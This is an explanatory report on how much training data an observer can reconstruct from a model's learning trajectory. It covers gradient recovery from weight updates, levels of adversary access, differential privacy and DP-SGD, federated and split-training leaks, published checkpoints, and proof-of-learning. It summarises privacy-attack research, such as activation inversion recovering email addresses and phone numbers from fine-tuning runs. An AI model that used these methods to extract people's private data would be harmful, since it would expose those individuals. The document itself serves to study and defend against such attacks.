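# Reconstructing training data from a full learning trajectory

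## What is a learning trajectory, and what does it mean to observe one?

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which depends on a few examples from the training data. The resulting sequence of weight vectors, $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_T$, is the model's learning trajectory, and each vector in it is an iterate. Most people use only the last iterate, often through an interface that hides its weights. Observing the trajectory means seeing the earlier iterates as well. The change between two neighbouring iterates depends directly on far fewer examples than the finished model does. This report is about how much of those examples, which might be photographs, medical records or paragraphs of email, an observer can reconstruct.

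### One training step

Each training step uses the loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the model's output and the right answer. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) defines the loss on a dataset as the average of the losses on its examples, and the goal of training is to find weights that make this average acceptably small. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction.

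Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent therefore draws a small batch $B_t$ at each step and averages over that alone:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x, y), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step length. An epoch is the number of steps it takes to process as many examples as the dataset holds. Neural networks of the sort described in *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) often train for tens to hundreds of epochs, so a single example can influence many steps.

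The arithmetic is easy to see in a model with one weight, $\theta$, that predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $(\theta x - y)x$. Training starts at $\theta_0 = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$ and a batch of two examples, $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$. Their gradients are $(2-6)\cdot 2 = -8$ and $(1-2)\cdot 1 = -1$, which average $-4.5$, so the new weight is $1 + 0.45 = 1.45$. The average loss on the two examples falls from 4.25 to about 2.48.

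An observer who sees the weight change from 1 to 1.45, and who knows the learning rate, can reverse the update to recover the exact batch gradient: $(1 - 1.45)/0.1 = -4.5$. This doesn't identify the batch, because the single example $(3, 4.5)$ would have produced the same gradient. A real network gives one such equation per weight, often millions in total, which reduces the ambiguity but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

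In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity from the model owner's side, asking whether a dishonest owner could replace a batch in the training record with a different one that has the same gradient. For fully connected networks, they wrote the problem as a system of linear equations. Infinitely many batches of real numbers may solve it, but a solution must also be valid data, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding such a solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. If the conjecture holds, forged batches would be hard to find, which would help an observer.

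The same work notes that two runs from the same starting weights and the same batches drift apart slightly, because floating-point addition gives slightly different results in different orders and software libraries choose the order at run time. An observer who tests a guessed batch by recomputing the step should therefore expect only a near match. These errors were often several orders of magnitude smaller than the mismatches from existing forgeries, so the test can still distinguish right guesses from wrong ones quite well.

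Many runs use a more elaborate rule than plain gradient descent. With momentum, the optimiser (the part of the training program that turns gradients into steps) keeps a running sum $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t$ and moves the weights by $-\eta m_t$. Someone who has seen every iterate and knows $\eta$ and $\beta$ can recover the gradient, since two successive moves give $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$, and $g_t = m_t - \beta m_{t-1}$. Recovering the gradient is harder with Adam, another common optimiser, which divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. At the first step, this ratio is close to 1 or -1 for almost every weight, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ whatever the size of its gradient. The iterates from that step therefore reveal little more than the signs of the gradient, although the optimiser's internal state still holds the magnitudes.

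### Levels of access

Security research calls whoever is trying to learn the secret the adversary, without implying malice. From the least access to the most, an adversary might have:

1. Queries to the final model. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy definitions, represent this as an oracle that takes an input and returns the model's output. The oracle may return only the top label, or stop answering after a fixed number of queries. The usual name is black-box access.
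2. The final weights $\theta_T$, or white-box access. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) works here: the attacker has the trained parameters and nothing else, and tries to recover the training samples.
3. The first and last weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) comes close to this, with an attack that uses all the trained weights plus the initial weights of the last layer.
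4. Some checkpoints, meaning iterates that somebody saved, with the first and last among them.
5. Every iterate. Together with knowledge of the training algorithm and its settings, this makes a full-trajectory adversary.
6. Every iterate and further records of the run: the optimiser's state, a list of which examples went into which batch, or, in federated learning (where clients keep their data and send model updates to a server), each client's separate update.

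An adversary confined to the final model, whether by queries or by reading its weights, is a finished-model adversary.

Each level on this list can imitate the ones before it. With the weights and the architecture one can run the model and answer any query oneself; with every iterate one can throw away all but the first and the last. In general, suppose the adversary can compute a weaker observation $O_{\text{weak}}$ from a stronger one as $h(O_{\text{strong}})$. Any attack $A$ that works on the weaker observation then works on the stronger one too, by applying $h$ first and running $A$ on the result. So

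$$\max_A \Pr[A(O_{\text{strong}}) \text{ succeeds}] \;\ge\; \max_A \Pr[A(O_{\text{weak}}) \text{ succeeds}].$$

Extra access never reduces what an adversary can learn with the best possible attack. An experiment can easily recover less from a full trajectory than from the final weights alone, but only because the attack on the trajectory was poorly designed.

The list also simplifies, because some kinds of access can't be ranked against each other. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) studies an adversary who can query a series of checkpoints but never sees the weights. Neither this adversary nor one who holds only the final weights can do everything the other can, so neither ranks above the other. The extra records at the top of the list can't be ranked either, because neither the batch lists nor the optimiser's state contains the other.

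The term "white-box" also needs care. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, which would leave nothing to reconstruct. On privacy, the taxonomy covers attacks on deployed models but not observers of the training run.

### Why the ordering does not give the size of the gain

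The two sides of the inequality above can be equal. For example, if a run consists of one step from public starting weights, anyone who downloads the final weights has the whole trajectory, so someone who observed the training learns nothing more.

At the other extreme, two releases together can reveal information that neither reveals alone. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, give the example of a company that announces an average salary of \$500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and then announces an average of \$505,000. The second average alone reveals almost nothing about the new employee's salary, but with both averages it can be calculated as $26 \times 505{,}000 - 25 \times 500{,}000$, or \$630,000.

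If the one-weight model takes a second step from 1.45, on the examples $(3, 6)$ and $(1, 3)$, the gradients are $-4.95$ and $-1.55$. Their average is $-3.25$, which moves the weight to 1.775. Someone who saw all three weights knows that the two batch gradients were $-4.5$ and $-3.25$, while someone who saw only the first and last knows just that they add up to $-7.75$. In a real run the sum has thousands of terms or more, and an adversary who sees only the first and last weights doesn't know the weights at which each term was computed.

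Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, note that an adversary who sees gradients works with information from one batch, whereas their own attack on finished models has to invert the entire training procedure. This explains why their attack is harder, but not how much more an observer of training gets in practice. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2021 that access to the final model was almost as good as access to all the earlier ones. However, their adversary only had to decide whether one specially made example had been in the training data of a model whose training included random noise. It used the intermediate models only by taking the average or the maximum of their losses on that example, which discards nearly everything in the differences between the models.

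### What the adversary knows and what it can change

How much someone can infer from the same files depends on what else they know. For example, they can calculate the gradient from the step between 1 and 1.45 only if they know that $\eta$ was 0.1. This background knowledge includes the architecture, loss function, learning rate and batch size, as well as anything they know about the data.

At one end of the range, *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) assumes an adversary who knows the architecture and can inspect every part of the model but knows nothing about the data distribution. At the other end, Balle and colleagues define an informed adversary who has the $n-1$ training records other than the target, the released weights, the training algorithm with its settings and, optionally, some side knowledge about the target.

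Almost nobody is in that position, and Balle and colleagues themselves call the adversary unrealistic. They study it anyway because a defence that withstands the informed adversary also withstands weaker ones, and because differential privacy, the main formal defence, implicitly assumes an adversary of this kind. In their experiments, knowing the model's initial weights significantly improved the reconstructions, but good reconstructions did not require knowing how examples were randomly assigned to batches. This result is for attacks on a finished model, and it supports giving "first and last weights" a level of its own.

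An observer can also combine the trajectory with prior knowledge of the training data. Suppose an observer of the toy run knows that $(1, 2)$ was in the first batch of two. The batch gradients sum to $2 \times (-4.5) = -9$ and the known example contributed $-1$, so the unknown one must have contributed $-8$. An informed full-trajectory adversary with the batch lists can do this subtraction at every step of plain gradient descent, recovering the target's own gradient, up to rounding error, whenever the target is in the batch.

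A passive adversary only observes, while an active one changes something, such as the data or the updates, to make the secret easier to read. Nasr and colleagues test six adversaries that vary in both what they see and what they can change. The weakest queries a finished model about an ordinary example. The next inserts a malicious example into the training data and sees the final model, and another inserts the same kind of example and sees every intermediate model. Stronger versions adapt the malicious example during training or alter the gradients directly. The strongest also designs the entire dataset. When two adversaries differ in both what they see and what they can change, the difference in their success does not measure the value of observation. Unless stated otherwise, the full-trajectory adversary here is passive.

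### Membership, attributes and content

Privacy attacks also differ in what they reveal. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the adversary knows part of a training record and infers the rest, such as a sensitive field. Reconstruction recovers the content of a training example, exactly or approximately.

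The term "model inversion" has a less consistent meaning. Some authors use it for attribute inference, and others for attacks that generate a typical member of a class. In *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks on image models, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note the criticism that such attacks recover only one representative sample per class. This report does not count an averaged-looking face as a reconstruction, because it is not anyone's photograph.

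Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, which explains why reconstruction is so much harder. An adversary who can reconstruct a training example can infer membership with little extra work. Balle and colleagues show this for an informed adversary who has to decide which of two candidates, $z_0$ or $z_1$, was in the data. The adversary reconstructs the target and picks the nearer candidate. This guess is right whenever the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the two candidates, provided the error measure obeys the triangle inequality.

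Turning a membership test into a reconstruction attack requires a list of candidates to test. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel, the complete list has $256^{3072}$ entries, which is too many to test. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that the conversion works when the adversary designs the data distribution. In their basic construction, the $n$ training points come from a known list of $n^2/\delta$ candidates, where $\delta$ is a small failure probability, and the adversary runs the membership test on every candidate. For the output to contain only true training points with probability $1 - O(\delta)$, the test's false-positive rate must be of order $\delta^2/n^2$. With $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that means a hundred million candidates and, ignoring constants,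 about one false positive in ten billion tests. Published membership attacks are considered strong at far higher false-positive rates, so evidence of membership leakage should not be treated as evidence of reconstruction.

### How to score a reconstruction

Exact match is the obvious criterion for judging a reconstruction of text or a credit-card number, but it is too strict for images, so researchers use a distance instead. Mean squared error compares two images pixel by pixel. Perceptual measures such as LPIPS compare a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and are designed to match human judgements of similarity. The two kinds of measure can disagree. For example, shifting a sharp photograph by a few pixels greatly increases its pixel error but leaves its content recognisable, while a grey blur may score tolerably even if nobody in it can be identified. Balle and colleagues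 regard the threshold for success as a policy question. If the secret is a car's licence plate, a reconstruction that shows the plate legibly is a breach even if the background is wrong.

A score also needs a comparison with what the adversary could have guessed without the model. Salem and colleagues use the adversary's advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\Pr[\text{success}] - G}{1 - G},$$

where $G$ is the success rate of a guess from prior knowledge alone. If 90% of a population shares some attribute, an attack that infers it correctly 92% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Averages can mislead here too. A membership attack may do no better than a coin toss over a whole population and still identify a few people with near certainty, so many researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

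Choosing $G$ for reconstruction is surprisingly hard. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which each picture is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. An attacker who always outputs the Mona Lisa nearly always matches a training image but has learned nothing. If that guess sets the baseline, though, the baseline is close to 1, and even an attacker who extracts a citizen's photograph cannot beat it. The paper instead checks the attacker's output against both the real dataset and a fresh one from the same distribution, using the result on the fresh dataset as the baseline. The Mona Lisa matches both datasets, while a private photograph matches only the real one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that any single definition of reconstruction covers every case, and Wen and colleagues found no consensus on metrics.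 Success rates from different experiments are therefore seldom comparable without checking what counted as success in each.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

The standard formal protection does not mention reconstruction at all. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect what comes out. Write $M(D)$ for everything that a randomised training procedure releases when it runs on dataset $D$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one example, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

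$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely with your record in the data as without it. An adversary who starts out 50% confident that your record is in the data can become at most 73% confident. At $\varepsilon = 8$, an output can be nearly 3,000 times as likely, and the adversary's confidence can reach 99.97%. A nonzero $\delta$ allows a small probability that the bound fails, and Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one over the size of the dataset.

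Two properties of the guarantee matter for trajectories. First, post-processing cannot weaken it, because an adversary cannot learn more from a protected release than the release contains, which is also why the levels of access are ordered. Second, guarantees compose, so several private releases from the same data are jointly private, with a larger $\varepsilon$.

DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it, applies this to training by changing the gradient step. Each example enters the batch independently with probability $q = L/N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $L$ the expected batch size. The algorithm computes each example's gradient separately and clips it, which means scaling it down if its length exceeds a bound $C$. It then adds the clipped gradients together with Gaussian noise and takes the step:

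$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right), \qquad \mathrm{clip}_C(v) = \frac{v}{\max(1, \|v\|_2/C)}.$$

In the toy run, take $C = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $L = 2$. The gradients $-8$ and $-1$ become $-2$ and $-1$. If the noise, which has standard deviation 2, is $0.8$, the total is $-2.2$ and the weight moves to 1.11. The observer can still invert the update to recover the noisy average, $-1.1$, exactly, but can no longer tell how much of it is noise. No single example could have shifted the total by more than 2.

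The remaining task is to add up the privacy loss over all the steps, and Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter way to do this. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, their method gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. Although the algorithm outputs only $\theta_T$, this accounting treats every iterate as visible, so its $\varepsilon$ also holds against a full-trajectory adversary, provided the batches stay secret. The privacy loss per step is low partly because the adversary cannot tell whether the target was in the batch, which reduces that step's $\varepsilon$ roughly in proportion to $q$, or about a hundredfold for batches of 1%. That reduction no longer applies if the adversary also has the batch lists.

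## Who can observe a training run while it happens?

A company that trains a model on its own machines doesn't have to show the run to anyone. But many runs involve several parties that don't fully trust one another, and each must see part of the run to do its share of the work. Some developers also publish their saved weights or hand them over as evidence of how they trained the model. Few of these arrangements expose every iterate, but several expose information that the iterates don't contain, such as one client's separate gradient or the network's internal response to one sentence.

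### Federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for phones, so that photographs and typed messages could improve a shared model without leaving the device. In each training round, the server sends the current global model to a random fraction of the clients, each selected client computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into the next global model.

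In the simpler version, federated SGD or FedSGD, client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$ over all of its $n_k$ examples. The server then takes a single step,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold between them. The server receives every $g_k$ separately, so it sees more than a full-trajectory adversary, who could work out only the weighted sum. Each $g_k$ comes from one person's data, perhaps a few dozen examples. Gradient inversion, which reconstructs a batch from its gradient, can recover images and text in this setting even when the server follows the protocol honestly, as *Hear No Evil* (2025) notes. McMahan and colleagues had already pointed out an easy case. If the model has a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary and sees a message only as a set of words, the gradient is nonzero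 exactly at the words that the user typed.

FedSGD needs many rounds of communication, which is slow over phone connections. Federated averaging (FedAvg) therefore has each client take several steps before it replies. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of size $B$, makes $E$ passes over them and returns the resulting weights, which the server averages. The client takes $u_k = E n_k / B$ local steps per round. For example, a client with 600 images that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps, and the server sees only the weights before the first step and after the last.

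The one-weight model shows what information the server loses under FedAvg. Suppose a client holds the examples $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$ and receives $\theta = 1$, with $\eta = 0.1$. Under FedSGD it sends the average gradient, $-4.5$. Under FedAvg with one pass and batches of one, it might use $(2, 6)$ first, which moves the weight to 1.8, and then $(1, 2)$, which moves it to 1.82. In the other order the weight goes to 1.1 and then to 1.86. The server receives only the final weight, 1.82 or 1.86, and not the intermediate weight at which the client computed its second gradient. It therefore has the first and last weights of a short private training run, and gets a new pair each time that client takes part.

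A client sees much less. It receives the global model in the rounds that it joins, and other clients' updates reach it only as part of an average. How well the average hides them depends on the number of participants. With two clients that both join every round, the first can subtract its own contribution from the next global model and recover the second client's weights exactly:

$$\theta^{(2)}_{t+1} = \frac{n}{n_2}\left(\theta_{t+1} - \frac{n_1}{n}\,\theta^{(1)}_{t+1}\right).$$

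With thousands of participants, the same subtraction leaves a mixture of thousands of updates. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr included this difference between server and client in their taxonomy of attacks, and found that the server could infer membership more accurately than a client could. They also noted that a dishonest server can send any client an altered global model.

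*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Google's Android keyboard, Gboard. Under the older system, training one English language model took more than 8,600 rounds, with 6,500 devices in each. In the first 5,000 rounds, a phone could have taken part at most 8 times, at least 561 rounds apart, so it saw at most 8 of those 5,000 global models. If five hospitals trained a model together and all joined every round, each would see every global model.

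The Gboard server, by contrast, had direct access to whatever the phones uploaded. Google limited what the server could learn by adding noise and using secure aggregation, which lets a server compute the sum of the updates without seeing them individually. In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted training data, and the entire training program runs inside secure hardware that hides its memory from the operator. The operator sees the models that the program releases, perhaps one every ten rounds, and a list of the uploads used in each round, but not their contents. As with DP-SGD, revealing this list weakens the privacy guarantee, and Daly and colleagues expect that hiding it would let them prove a stronger one with the same noise.

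The new system also limits where a failed run can restart. If a run fails in round 206 after releasing a model at round 200, it can resume only from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205. Otherwise an operator could rerun earlier rounds, collect several releases with different random noise, and average out some of the noise.

### Machines that each hold part of the model

A federated client holds the whole model and a small part of the data. Developers use pipeline-parallel training for models too large for one machine. Each machine holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and the whole dataset passes through it in encoded form. The first stage turns text into activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and sends them on. Gradients travel in the opposite direction. In decentralised training, the machines may belong to strangers.

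Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, studied what one such stranger could read. They divided the fine-tuning of three language models into six stages and let the attacker run the third. The attacker does its share of the work correctly but keeps a copy of the activations it receives. It can't use ordinary gradient inversion because it lacks the other layers and their gradients.

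Their activation inversion attack gets around this with a public model and public text. The attacker downloads the pre-trained model that the victim is fine-tuning, runs text from WikiText through its early layers, and records the activations at the point where the attacker's own stage begins. The attacker then trains a second, 12-layer network to turn those activations back into text, and applies it to the private activations. This works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little. For the same text, the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was close to 1 in the early layers and stayed above 0.5 in the later ones.

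The attacker recovered most of the text. On a dataset of invented personal records, it recovered 62% of email addresses from Bloom-7B1, 55% from GPT2-XL and 42% from LLaMA3-8B, counting only those with every letter and digit correct and in order. For phone numbers the rates were 42%, 25% and 16%. It recovered at least 95% of birthdays but few long random identifiers. When Dai and colleagues instead prompted the fine-tuned models with the rest of a person's record, they recovered 18%, 4% and none of the email addresses, and almost no phone numbers. The gap is unlikely to come from an unfair choice of training length, because five epochs of fine-tuning should have helped the prompting, by giving the models more chances to memorise the records, and hindered the activation attack, by moving the victim further from the public copy.

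The attack depends on having a close copy of the victim. When the second network had a different architecture, its output for Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B was nearly useless. If a run started from random weights, an attacker would also have no public model to download, so the results apply to fine-tuning.

An attacker with access to only one of six pipeline stages never sees most of the weights, so it has far less than a full-trajectory adversary in that respect. However, it receives separate activations for each token of each example, whereas a weight update combines the whole batch. Neither attacker can reproduce the other's observations, and the activations may well be more useful for recovering text.

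Split training uses the same division of layers to protect a data owner who rents computing power. The owner keeps the first layers, so the raw text stays on their own machines, and sends activations to the cloud. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) explains why the owner of a language model's training data usually has to keep the last layers too, leaving only the middle layers for the cloud to train. The training target at each position is the next token, so a server that computed the loss would need the text itself.

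Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a system of this kind that had passed its privacy test. The system compressed the activations, rotated them at random, added noise and mixed in decoys, so each message to the cloud had 32 rows for real tokens and 48 for decoys. The test covered these messages but not the gradients that the owner sends afterwards so the cloud can train its part. Since the loss ignored the decoys, their gradients were exactly zero. By looking for zeros, the cloud could pick out the real rows in all 4,096 messages in each of nine runs with different random seeds.

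An attacker who knows which rows are real may still recover little of their text. The attack on the contents correctly guessed between 0.65 and 1.50 more tokens per hundred than always choosing the most common token, which is right 5 to 6% of the time. Most of that gain came from the activations. With the defences off, a stronger attack beat the same kind of guess by up to 24 percentage points, so the defences hid most of the text from the attacks tried. In a version that gave the cloud fewer layers, clipping each row of the gradient and adding noise removed the pattern of zeros and raised the loss by about 0.01 nats. Politis and Pappas did not measure attacks that combine observations from many steps, although their cloud machine could record every step.

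### Published checkpoints

Anyone can download parts of some trajectories. The best-known collection is Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. According to *Pythia* (2023), they come from step 0, each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000.

This is about 0.1% of the iterates. Each step uses 1,024 sequences, which *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) counts as 2,097,152 tokens. The difference between two later checkpoints is therefore the sum of a thousand updates, computed from about two billion tokens at weights that nobody published. Only the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 have a checkpoint immediately before and after them, and both fall in the warm-up phase, when the learning rate is still very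 small.

Pythia's training data is public too, and *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that every model saw it in the same published order. Nothing secret is left to reconstruct, but researchers can use Pythia to test attacks by comparing a reconstruction with the sequences the model saw. That comparison depends on accurate records, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints and data order might not match.

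More recent open models vary in how much of the run they expose:

- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with checkpoints and training data for every stage, according to InfoQ's *Olmo 3 Release Provides Full Transparency into Model Development and Training* (2025). Its first stage alone lasted 1,413,814 steps, and the checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) are 1,000 steps apart or more, except at the very end.
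- K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, has several public checkpoints and all of its training data, as Brand and Lambert (2026) report.
- The release described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has weights from each major stage, data mixtures and code.
- OpenEuroLLM has published checkpoints of its 9-billion-parameter Prelude model while the run was still going, so outsiders could follow it live.

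None of these descriptions lists the optimiser's state, which matters for models trained with Adam because the weights alone don't determine the next step. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a suite of language models with a more exact record of the data. The suite comes with its data order and a tool that traces any step to the rows of the source files it used. Its developers checked 170 sequences this way, and all of them matched what the model had read. Anyone with the right batches, a checkpoint that includes the optimiser's state, and enough computing power can rerun the missing steps, up to rounding error, but an adversary without the data can't.

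### Proving how a model was trained

A developer may need to show that it trained a model itself, or that it used only permitted data. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping a record of the run as evidence. The record contains the weights at every $k$-th step, the list of examples in each batch, a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch's data, and the training settings. The developer encrypts the record so that only a chosen verifier can open it. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps and checks that the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

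To repeat a step, the verifier needs the batch. Weights alone would show that the model changed, but not that a particular dataset changed it, so the evidence has to include the very examples that the developer may want to keep private. Jia and colleagues reduce the disclosure by letting the developer publish only the fingerprints at first and hand over examples when the verifier asks for them. If an epoch has $S$ steps, training lasts $E$ epochs, and the verifier checks $Q$ stretches of $k$ steps in each epoch, the expected share of the dataset that it receives is

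$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}.$$

Suppose the verifier checks 10 consecutive steps out of every 1,000. After one epoch it has 1% of the data, but after 100 epochs it has 63%, because each epoch shuffles the examples into new batches. It also knows where those examples appear in the batches it didn't request. If the developer saved every iterate, the verifier would be a full-trajectory adversary with the batch lists and most of the training set. It would then be close to the informed adversary, who can subtract the gradients of known examples.

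All this disclosure doesn't make the proof secure. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, built false records that passed verification and took less computation than honest training. The disclosure matters less if the verifier supplied the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a hypothetical public data trust that asks developers for checkpoints, batch lists and optimiser state to check that they trained only on the trust's data.

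Cryptographic methods can verify a training run without revealing its contents. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines zero-knowledge proofs of training, in which the developer commits to the data, the randomness and the model, and the verifier learns only that the three are consistent. Fang and colleagues noted in 2022 that such methods were difficult to scale to deep learning, which was why proof-of-learning had not used them.

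### Insiders, cloud hosts and stolen checkpoints

An employee, a cloud provider or an intruder who can read a run's storage might have any of these records. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, often with the optimiser's state, so that they can recover from a crash. The trajectory is useful for reconstruction only to someone who can read the checkpoints but not the training data, because the data is encrypted, stored elsewhere or already deleted.

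Fang and colleagues mention insider access as one way to obtain someone else's model, and Politis and Pappas assume that an attacker fully controls the cloud machine. Both are assumptions made for a security analysis, not documented thefts of a training run.

| Position | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Federated server, FedSGD | Every global model and each client's gradient | The examples behind each gradient |
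| Federated server, FedAvg | Every global model and each client's weights after its local steps | The client's intermediate weights and the order of its batches |
| Federated server with secure aggregation | Every global model and the sum of the updates | Each client's separate update |
| Federated client | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own data | Other rounds and other clients' separate updates |
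| Operator of Google's secure-hardware system | Released models and the list of uploads used in each round | The contents of the uploads and the unreleased models |
| One stage of a pipeline | Its own layers at every step, plus the activations and gradients that pass through | The other layers and the text |
| Cloud server in split training | The middle of the model, incoming activations and returned gradients | The first and last layers, the text and the loss |
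| Downloader of public checkpoints | Weights at the saved steps, often with the training data | The steps in between and usually the optimiser's state |
| Proof-of-learning verifier | Weights at every $k$-th step, batch lists, fingerprints and the examples it requests | The other examples, and the weights between checkpoints in stretches it cannot rerun |
| Holder of stolen checkpoints | Whichever iterates the run saved, perhaps with the optimiser's state | The steps in between, and the data if it was stored elsewhere |

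## How can a single training step reveal the examples used in it?

Someone who has a model's weights from before and after a training step can calculate how much each weight changed. To recover the examples used in that step, such as photographs or sentences, they must first work out the gradient from these changes, then the examples from the gradient. In some networks, a single division recovers an example from the gradient.

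### From weights to a gradient

For plain gradient descent, the gradient can be computed from the change in parameters as $g_t = (\theta_t - \theta_{t+1})/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With momentum, the calculation also requires the previous parameter change. Adam is harder to undo because the size of the gradient at the first step can't be recovered from that step or from later ones.

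For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. In the notation of *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024),

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for averages that started at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient for one weight were 100 times smaller throughout training, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ would both be 100 times smaller, and their ratio would stay the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, gradients of 4 and then 2 lower the weight by $\eta$ and then by about $0.93\eta$. Gradients of 0.04 and then 0.02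 lower it by practically the same amounts. The weight's path therefore constrains how later gradients compare with the first, but it doesn't determine their overall size.

*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) shows that two consecutive weight vectors determine the ratio in Adam's update, but not the gradient that went into it. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Given the learning rate $\eta$ and the decay coefficient $\lambda$, the ratio is exactly $(\theta_t - \theta_{t+1})/\eta - \lambda\theta_t$.

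The gradient $g_t$ can be recovered if the optimiser's running averages of the gradients, $m$, were saved at two neighbouring steps, since $g_t = (m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1})/(1-\beta_1)$. At the first step, one set of averages is enough because $m$ started at zero. A single checkpoint that includes the optimiser's averages can also be used to recover the previous weights. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) does this by running the AdamW update backwards from the current weights, which is exact in theory but subject to 32-bit rounding in practice. As Ding notes, public releases usually contain only weights, so people who download them can't do either calculation.

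### Dividing one gradient by another

A fully connected layer takes an input vector $x$ and computes $z = Wx + b$. Each row of $W$, together with its entry of the bias vector $b$, belongs to one neuron. Let $\delta$ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_W \ell = \delta x^\top, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = \delta.$$

Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by a single number $\delta$, which is also that row's entry in the bias gradient. For example, if the input is $x = (2, -1)$ and a neuron has $\delta = 0.5$, its row of the weight gradient is $(1, -0.5)$ and its bias entry is $0.5$. Dividing the row by the bias entry gives $(2, -1)$.

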